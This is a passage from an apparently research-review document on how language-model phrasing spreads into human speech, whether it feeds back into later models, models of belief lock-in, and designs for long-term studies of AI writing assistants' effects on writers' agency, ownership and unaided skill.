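A writer can paste in "delve" without making it part of their own vocabulary, so unscripted speech, in which people have to think of the word themselves, is a better test of adoption. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words such as "significant" had become more common in machine-learning conference talks, but speakers often write talks in advance and may use AI to do it. Political speeches have the same problem. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated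 content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports that more than 15% of UK parliamentary motions contained at least one AI-generated paragraph by 2026.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They started with 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI and that had become much more common after ChatGPT's release, but only 20 of these occurred in the podcasts. For comparison, they tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve".

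The AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average, and the synonyms about 3%, which could be due to chance. Fourteen of the 20 AI-associated words became more common, but "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly.

Some of these changes rest on small word counts. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but only from roughly 15 uses to roughly 40. Although the number of episodes was balanced, the number of words was not, because some podcasts grew longer. The Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers AI, supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones. Anderson and colleagues note that "align" may have risen because people now talk more about aligning AI with human values.

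They do not claim that AI caused the increase, because nobody can observe how people would have talked without ChatGPT. Many of the words were already becoming more common in writing before 2022, and words sometimes spread quickly on their own, as "awesome" and "touch base" did in the 2000s. Models may have learned to favour words that were already spreading and then made them more common still.

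### Were the words already spreading?

Testing that explanation requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a counterfactual baseline. Yakura and colleagues built one for each word using a method called synthetic control. They combined other words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid, so that the combination's past frequency closely matched that of the word being studied. They then used the combination's frequency after ChatGPT's release to estimate how often people would have used the word without AI.

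They applied this to 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as spontaneous conversation, based partly on signs such as hesitations and filler words. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below the prediction.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
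| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

Of the 36 words that GPT models overused most, 28 were more common after the release than predicted. The increase was clear for 13 of them, and two other words were clearly less common than predicted.

To check whether the words had already been taking off, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. They found acceleration only at the real release date, so a steady earlier trend doesn't explain the rise. One word might happen to take off in late 2022, but a whole group of AI-associated words is unlikely to do so by coincidence. ChatGPT may still have amplified words that some people already liked.

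"Delve" later fell below its predicted level in podcasts, which suggests that people began to avoid it. In the sample of podcasts from all categories, though, its use could be anywhere from 7% to 57% below the prediction. In CHI papers, the word only returned to its level before ChatGPT. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. "Underscore" became less common in science and technology podcasts even as it spread in CHI papers, so its rise in papers probably comes mostly from AI drafts.

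Yakura and colleagues studied only English-language podcasts, whose hosts and guests may not talk like other people. They also didn't know which speakers used chatbots, so some may have picked up the words from their own chats and others from articles or colleagues. The evidence that speech changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that reading AI text changed it.

### The weakest step: back into the models

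There is little evidence that people's adoption of AI phrasing feeds back into later models. Developers train models on web text, a growing share of which comes from AI. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes earlier findings that models trained on their own output lose rare forms and become less varied. Yakura and colleagues point out that fresh human language was supposed to prevent this, and would do so less well if people had absorbed AI phrasing. But none of these studies measured whether words people adopted made a later model more likely to use them.

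The history of individual words suggests that the loop is easy to break. GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than earlier models did, even though the word had become common online. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that AI-favoured words in scientific papers rose and then dropped as models changed. The pattern affected slightly over a thousand of the 14,484 words examined, or about 7%.

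Models may also acquire verbal habits independently of the loop. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the phrase "rather than" was seven times as common in language-technology papers in 2026 as in 2019, and that the people and models who rate AI responses during training tend to prefer responses containing it. They suspect that training on these ratings created the habit, since a contrast can look good in one response but become tiresome over a whole paper. A developer could therefore give a new model a verbal habit that the web did not yet have.

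### Models of lock-in

Some researchers worry about lock-in, where a system's outputs reinforce its own tendencies until alternatives disappear. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this for beliefs. In the model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements. The AI combines everyone's estimates, and each person combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. People treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI.

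Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If it is above 1, chance errors in the early measurements grow faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 push the factor above 1.

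This condition is harder to meet if the AI gives each person less weight as the number of users grows. If each person's weight is 1/(N − 1), so that the whole crowd counts as much as one person, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning people must trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink in larger groups.

They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that knew only the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one extreme. New evidence might have pulled the simulated people back, but they received none.

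Qiu and colleagues also analysed messages that 167,062 people sent to a ChatGPT site over a year. On their main measure, the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion began to fall, or fell faster, at each of three switches to a new model version. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. People may have used a new version for different tasks, which would change their messages without changing their beliefs. The researchers say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Their study measured ideas, so it provides no direct evidence of lock-in for phrasing.

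### Influence on people who never use AI

Someone who has never used a chatbot may say "meticulous" because they heard it from a podcast host who picked it up from one. By Wegner and Wheatley's account, the speaker would probably feel fully in control, because they would see no cause for the word except their own thought. Asking people how much control they have over their writing would not reveal this influence, since even people who had just talked to a chatbot rarely noticed that they had adopted its words.

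Unknowingly picking up a word from AI does not necessarily reduce a person's agency, since people have always learned words from others without knowing where they came from. With AI, though, a few companies' choices can affect how very many people talk, and people can't correct for an influence they don't notice. This matters little for "boast" or "meticulous", but it would matter more if opinions spread the same way. Slanted assistants can shift the opinions of people who reject their suggestions, but researchers would still need to test whether those people pass the slant on to others who never saw it.

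People who don't use AI also lose a little of their own voice when they drop a favourite word such as "delve" to avoid being suspected of using it.

Influence on non-users also makes it harder to measure how assistants affect their users. Suppose users' writing moves five points towards AI style on some scale over several years, and non-users' writing moves two points because of what they read and hear. A study comparing the two groups would find a three-point difference and underestimate the total effect on users.

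## Longitudinal designs that could reveal the effects

To find out whether an assistant has changed someone's writing, researchers need to know how that person would have written without it. Nobody can observe that, so every long-term design needs a substitute, such as the writing of a similar group of people or the same person's writing at another time.

Following users over time isn't enough to show that AI caused a change. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres. Before the centres introduced AI, unassisted doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The doctors may have lost skill, but their patients or workload may also have changed. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people were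 tested on new items just after using AI, and their accuracy fell over the weeks. No group went without AI, so boredom could explain the fall just as well.

### Randomized access and a later unaided test

The most direct design has four steps:

1. Everyone writes without an assistant, so researchers know where each person started.
2. Researchers randomly choose who gets an assistant.
3. Both groups write for weeks or months.
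4. The assistant group loses access, and everyone writes alone.

If the groups differ in the last step by more than chance can explain, the difference is a carry-over effect. Liu and colleagues used this design in their fractions and reading experiments, but fitted the whole sequence into one session. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before the last test, and the same design would work over a year.

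The timing of the last step matters, because people who have just lost a tool may behave unusually. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep diaries. One graduate student stopped polishing English emails to a professor and put tasks off until the study was over. A writing test in those four days might have made this look like lost skill, when the student was partly waiting to use ChatGPT again. Participants also felt more ownership of the work they did without the models. Testing people on the day they lose access and again a month later would help separate early reactions from lasting changes.

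This design measures the effect of having access, which can be very different from the effect of using it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave some customer service agents an assistant that suggested replies. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. Comparing heavy users with light ones would not isolate the effect of use, because agents with less experience and lower customer ratings tended to use it more.

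### Crossover

In a crossover study, each writer works both with and without the assistant, in random order. Comparing writers with themselves removes differences in talent and in how generously people rate, so researchers need fewer participants. The design works well for effects that end when writers stop using the assistant, but it can mislead when effects last, because the first period then changes the results of the second.

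Suppose using an assistant lowers writers' sense of ownership by 1.0 point, and people who have used it feel 0.4 points less ownership of what they later write alone. In the first period, the gap between the group using the assistant and the group writing alone is 1.0. After the groups swap, the gap is only 0.6, because the people now writing alone still feel 0.4 points less ownership. The average of the two gaps is 0.8, which understates the immediate effect and does not show the lasting one.

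Adding two groups that don't swap solves this. One uses the assistant in both periods, and the other writes alone in both. In the second period, researchers can then compare people who have stopped using the assistant with people who have written alone throughout, which reveals the 0.4 difference. The four-month study by Kosmyna and colleagues had only the two swapping groups in its last session, and Stanković and colleagues recommend adding control groups to that session.

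### Staggered rollouts

Companies often release a tool in one place before another, which creates a comparison that researchers could not easily arrange themselves. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied the petition website Change.org, whose AI tool drafts a petition from a short description. The tool reached everyone in the United States, Great Britain and Canada on October 2, 2023, eleven weeks before it reached Australia. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

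effect = (change in countries with the tool) − (change in Australia)

If petitions had become 60 words longer in the first three countries and 6 words longer in Australia, the estimated effect would be 54 words. Subtracting Australia's change removes the influence of anything that affected all four countries equally, such as people using ChatGPT on their own. The method assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool, and the researchers checked that the trends had been parallel before it arrived.

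Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. The average similarity between petitions, measured with embeddings, rose by 0.056 from 0.240. Raters judged petitions from writers with access to the tool to be better written (d = 0.96) and more persuasive (d = 0.86) than earlier ones. But petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

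Corpus and colleagues also examined 4,611 people who returned after at least six months to write a second petition. Second petitions were 39% longer than first ones among people who gained access to the AI writing assistant in between, but only 6–7% longer among people who had access both times or neither time. The odds of receiving a comment fell by 25% among people who gained access, but they fell by 34% among people who had access both times, so gaining access may not have caused the decline.

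The petitions may have gained no extra support because their writers felt less ownership and so promoted them less. Corpus and colleagues suggest this but could not test it, because the website's public data contain no ownership ratings. A rollout also stops being useful for long-term research once everyone has the tool. If Change.org had kept a small random group of users without it for a year, researchers could have tracked the effects for that long.

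Researchers can use a similar method if people choose when to start using AI, but the comparison is weaker. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of 26,000 students who began using AI at different times. Scores on regular closed-book exams fell within six months, but the full decline in entrance exam scores, between 18% and 24%, took about two years to appear. A one-year study would have missed part of it. But the students reported their own starting dates, and those who started early might have done worse anyway.

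### Randomized encouragement

Researchers often can't forbid people to use AI, but they can randomly encourage some of them to use it more. Lau (2026), in *AI Tutor in the Business Economics Classroom*, registered a trial in which about 230 undergraduates would receive one to four emails promoting an AI tutor. The tutor's logs record how much each student uses it.

The effect of using AI then comes from a ratio:

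effect of use = (difference in outcome) / (difference in use)

Suppose encouragement raises the share of people who use an assistant from 50% to 70%, and the encouraged group's unaided writing is 0.06 standard deviations worse than the other group's. The estimated effect of use is then a decline of 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.3 standard deviations. This estimate applies only to people who used the assistant because of the encouragement, and it assumes that the encouragement affected writing only by increasing use of the assistant.

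The main drawback is the sample size needed. Detecting a difference of 0.06 instead of 0.3 takes 25 times as many people, or about 4,400 in each group. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) is a study of that size. The researchers took 34,340 scientific preprints posted in the first half of 2024 and randomly chose which authors would receive AI feedback on their drafts. For the next twelve months, they ran detection software on the authors' new papers to see whether the feedback led them to write with language models. This is close to an encouragement design, but the feedback could also have taught authors to write better, so any later change in their writing might not come from using AI.

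### Panels with keystroke and version logs

A panel study follows the same writers over time, and software can record how they work. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, built an editor that logs keystrokes and sorts them into planning, drafting and revising, following Flower and Hayes. Eleven writers used it for a longer piece over several sessions. The editor is meant to help writers understand their own process, but researchers could also use its logs to see whether, after six months, someone still plans before prompting, and how much of each suggestion remains in the final text.

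It is worth recording whether writers edit each suggestion before using it. In the Alibaba experiment, logs showed that agents sent more of the suggestions unchanged as time went on, while the share they edited first stayed about the same. A questionnaire at the end would probably have missed this change.

Logs also miss much of how writers use an assistant. The writers in the week-long study by Zhang and colleagues could ignore a suggestion, use it for inspiration or have the software apply it, and only the last leaves a clear trace in the document. Someone who reads a ChatGPT draft on their phone and retypes it will look like a fluent writer in the logs. A panel with no comparison group also can't show what caused a change. For example, people might accept more suggestions because they trust the assistant more, or because they have become busier.

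### Bans and outages

Sometimes an outside event removes the assistant. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023, comparing the daily output of more than 36,000 users of the code-storage website GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks.

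The ban came about four months after ChatGPT's release, so few people could have lost much skill by then. A similar ban now would affect people who have used AI for years, and researchers could apply the same method to prose. But people can get around a ban, and those who depend most on the tool have the strongest reason to.

Outages are harder to prepare for. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, cut off ChatGPT. An employer with version logs could have compared what staff who used ChatGPT wrote that day with what staff using a different assistant wrote. This would measure how much people depend on the tool over a few hours, but not whether they had lost skill, since many would wait for it to come back.

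### What can go wrong over a year

Members of the control group may use AI anyway. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 62% of the control group were interested when offered a look at the assistant after the task. Over a year, many of them would probably find an assistant themselves. Medical trials have the same problem. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that a median of 13% of the control group received the treatment in 23 mental health trials that measured this.

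If 13% of the control group use an assistant and 18% of the assistant group don't, the groups differ in use by 69 percentage points, and a true effect of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out that recruiting more people makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Researchers can correct it by dividing by the difference in use, as in the encouragement design, if they have measured that difference well. They can also assign whole classes or offices to one group, so that people don't see colleagues using a tool they lack. But people may then decide whether to take part based on which group their class or office is in.

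Some people will also refuse to go without AI. The research group METR (2026) had this problem when it paid 57 software developers to do tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. More developers than before declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that it had probably underestimated how much time AI saved.

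Dropout could bias a writing study in either direction. If the least confident writers leave the control group because they want AI, the remaining controls will be unusually good writers, and the assistant will look more harmful than it is. If people who have come to rely on the assistant skip the final unaided test, the assistant will look less harmful than it is. METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks to reduce this kind of problem. Researchers can also check whether the people who left scored differently at the start from those who stayed, although this won't reveal differences that developed later.

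An assistant might go through several versions during a year-long study, so a change in writers' sense of ownership could come from a new model instead of from experience with the assistant. When Change.org tested its tool for 26 weeks before the full launch, the estimated effects on petitions jumped as the company tried different instructions to the model. Researchers could keep one version throughout, but the results might be out of date by the time they appeared. They could also give each upgrade to a random half of the assistant group a month before the other half, which would measure the upgrade's effect.

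Repeated tests also change people, who may get better at timed essays or tire of them. Song and colleagues could not rule out either effect in their pilot study. A control group that takes the same tests would account for most of this. Researchers should also vary the order of the topics, so that a hard topic in month 9 isn't mistaken for a decline. A small extra group that writes only at the start and end would show how much the tests in between affected the results.

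Finally, norms may shift for everyone, including the control group. Anderson and colleagues found more AI-associated words in podcasts, which people in a control group also hear, so random assignment measures only what direct use adds. Comparing the control group's texts from month 0 and month 12 would show whether its writing had changed, but not why. Randomly assigning whole schools would capture influence between classmates, but not influence from the internet. Measuring the internet's influence would require comparisons with communities that have had little contact with AI text, and these are becoming hard to find.

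### Response shift

Attitudes can change as well as habits. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues had once thought that using language models was cheating, but came to think that people who didn't use them were losing out. Someone whose view has changed this much may also mean something different by "I wrote this myself".

The psychologist George Howard and colleagues named this problem in 1979, according to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. They had studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than they had at the start, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the programme had changed participants' idea of what counted as dogmatic. Their solution was the then-test, in which people rate their earlier selves again at the end, using their new standard.

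Writers could take a then-test by rereading their month-0 text in month 12 and rating it again by their current standards. This is one way to handle response shift, a change over time in what people mean by their ratings. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, compared 11 such methods and found none best. The then-test depends on memory, and people may lower their earlier rating to justify the effort they have made since. Rereading the text would help with memory, but it can't fully restore how writing it felt.

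Anchoring examples don't rely on participants' memory. At every wave (each round of measurement), participants rate short descriptions of imaginary writers on the same scale they use for themselves. One description might read, "Dana wrote a one-page outline. An assistant turned it into a five-page report, and Dana changed about one sentence in five." Participants rate from 1 to 7 how much the report is Dana's own. The description stays the same at every wave, so if its average rating changes, the participants' standard has probably moved. The table shows invented averages for a group using an assistant.

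| What participants rate | Month 0 | Month 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own assisted text | 3.5 | 4.8 | +1.3 |
| Dana's report | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |

Participants' ratings of ownership over their own texts rose by 1.3 points, but their ratings of Dana, an imaginary writer, also rose by 1.0 point from 2.5. Only about 0.3 points therefore reflect a change in how participants feel about their own texts. Researchers should include several imaginary writers, from one who sends a chatbot's draft unchanged to one who only asks for comments, because participants' standards may shift more in the middle of the scale than at the ends.

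The method assumes that participants judge Dana by the standard they apply to themselves, and that they all understand the description in the same way. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, asked 100 people with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis to rate the health of 16 imaginary patients, and 93 of them did so again three to six months later. Individuals often gave the same patient quite different ratings the second time, but the averages mostly showed no significant change. Topp and colleagues concluded that the method might not suit the study of response shift, at least for those patient groups and that questionnaire.

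Their data suggest a more limited use. With 93 people, each average change had a margin of error of roughly 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, so a large shift in a whole group's standard would have been visible, but correcting each person's rating would mostly add noise. When Topp and colleagues tested early versions of their descriptions, people struggled with the long ones. The team also avoided vague words such as "mild", as earlier research recommends, so that everyone would understand them the same way. For the same reason, "one sentence in five" is better than "light editing". Participants also found it harder to identify with problems they had never had, so a control group with no experience of AI drafts may rate Dana less consistently.

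### A twelve-month design

A full study could combine several of these designs. It would recruit people who write at least once a week but rarely with AI, since they are the most likely to accept a year without it. Its results would apply more to new users than to people who already rely on an assistant. As Song and colleagues recommend, researchers would group people by how much they usually use AI, then randomly assign half of each group to receive an assistant. Everyone would write in an editor that logs keystrokes and versions.

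The study would measure:

- **Judgement of agency**, with separate ratings for deciding what to say, building the argument and choosing the words.
- **Feeling of agency**, with a short intentional binding task that is identical for everyone. Binding weakens as people learn a task, so researchers should compare the two groups and not the months.
- **Ownership**, with the same questions each time and the anchoring examples.
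- **Declared authorship**, by having people publish a text and fill in the author field. The form should stay the same, since earlier experiments suggest that its design affects whom people credit.
- **Unaided writing**, scored by graders who don't know who had the assistant, along with people's confidence in writing on their own.
- **Share of accepted text**, from the logs, separating suggestions that writers left unchanged from those they edited.

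| When | What everyone does |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | Writes two texts alone, answers the questions and rates the anchoring examples |
| Months 3, 6 and 9 | Writes one text with their usual tools and one alone, answers the questions and rates the examples |
| Month 12 | Does the same. The assistant group loses access just before the unaided text |
| Four weeks later | Writes another text alone and answers the questions |

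The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is reasonable, because Contractor and Reyes found differences of about that size on style and clarity after a week. The standard formula, as given by Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

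The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

The month-0 texts reduce the number, because they explain some of the differences between people at the end. If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gains a factor of 1 − 0.6²:

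175 × 0.64 ≈ 112

If 30% of people drop out, the study has to start with 160 people in each group (112 / 0.7), or 320 in total.

The assumed correlation of 0.6 may be too high. Across 20 medical trials, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between starting and later ratings, and the correlation was lower after longer gaps. With a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 188 people per group at the start and 131 at the end. If 13% of the control group also use AI and 18% of the assistant group don't, the study needs about 335 people per group at the start even with a correlation of 0.6. A careful study would plan for the larger number or spend more on keeping people in their assigned groups.

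### Showing the texts to readers

The second stage would test the effects on readers. Each of the 224 writers who finish the study supplies one text from month 0 and two from month 12, one unaided and one written with their usual tools. Readers don't know who wrote a text, when, or whether AI helped. Half of the writers get one set of topics at the start and another at the end, and the other half get the same sets in reverse order, so readers can't guess the date from the topic.

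Some readers would rate the quality of individual texts and judge how confident the writer seems and what the writer believes. Writers would privately record their opinions beforehand, so researchers could check whether readers understood them. With five readers per text, this takes 3,360 ratings, or 280 readers rating 12 texts each.

Other readers see sets of ten texts by ten writers from the same group and month, all on one topic. They rate how varied each set is and list the different arguments they find. Raters who saw the Change.org petitions one at a time could have noticed that the writing had improved, but not that the petitions had become more alike. Researchers can draw many sets from the same texts, but treating every set as independent would make chance differences look significant, because the evidence still comes from 112 writers per group.

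The three texts from each writer also help explain any loss of variety. If only the assisted texts from month 12 have lost variety, that suggests the AI-generated text in them is the cause. If the assistant group's unaided texts have lost variety too, that suggests the writers are imitating the assistant. If both groups' unaided texts have become more alike, the norm has probably shifted for everyone.

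This stage would not show how readers respond to months of assisted text, because each reader takes part once. Measuring that would require a separate trial that randomly assigned readers to, for example, a weekly newsletter written with or without AI and counted how many still opened it after a year.

### Trials under way

The American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials lists several relevant studies. John August (2026) is the only participant in one of them, *AI in Writing* (AEARCTR-0017909), which randomly assigns August's social media posts and academic documents to one of three conditions. August writes without AI, drafts alone and uses AI to edit, or gives AI an outline and makes few changes to its draft. The plan covers 468 posts on LinkedIn and X and 30 documents, including papers and referee reports, and the trial runs until April 28, 2027.

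The main outcomes are how many readers like, comment on or share the posts, and an index of citations and journal decisions for the documents. August expects to be able to detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points in engagement, about a third of a standard deviation, but only very large effects on the documents. The registry lists a start date of September 2025 and a registration date of February 2026, so some posts may have appeared before the plan was public.

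August's followers see posts from all three conditions, so the crossover problem applies here too: a run of AI-written posts could affect how they respond to the next human one. Working with AI so often could also change August's unaided style. Comparing early and late posts from the no-AI condition would show whether the style had changed, though not whether AI was the cause. Because the study has only one writer, the results may not apply to anyone else. The plan does not include ratings of agency or ownership.

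Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, plan a longer, larger trial that will give 128 researchers, mainly doctoral students and junior female economists, either specialized AI tools for developing papers or feedback from a general-purpose AI. The trial is due to last until June 2028. Each person gets a private access link, and the control group will receive the specialized tools at the end, which reduces the temptation to use a colleague's link. With 64 people in each group, the trial can detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations but would probably miss one of 0.3. Because both groups have AI, the trial can't show how either kind of help compares with having none.

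*AI-Assisted Writing for Teaching Reading and English as a Second Language (ESL)* (Athey, Koutout and Wang, 2026) is a registered trial that gave children in India AI-assisted stories through a reading app for twelve weeks, from January to April 2026. That is much longer than most experiments on readers, which last a single sitting, but children learning to read may respond differently from adults who read for work or pleasure.

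The main outcomes in Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla's trial are papers submitted and published, job satisfaction and work-life balance. Its platform also logs how people use the tools. If every six months participants also wrote one page without AI and rated how much their latest paper felt like their own, the trial would provide two years of data on unaided writing and sense of ownership, which most studies measure only once.
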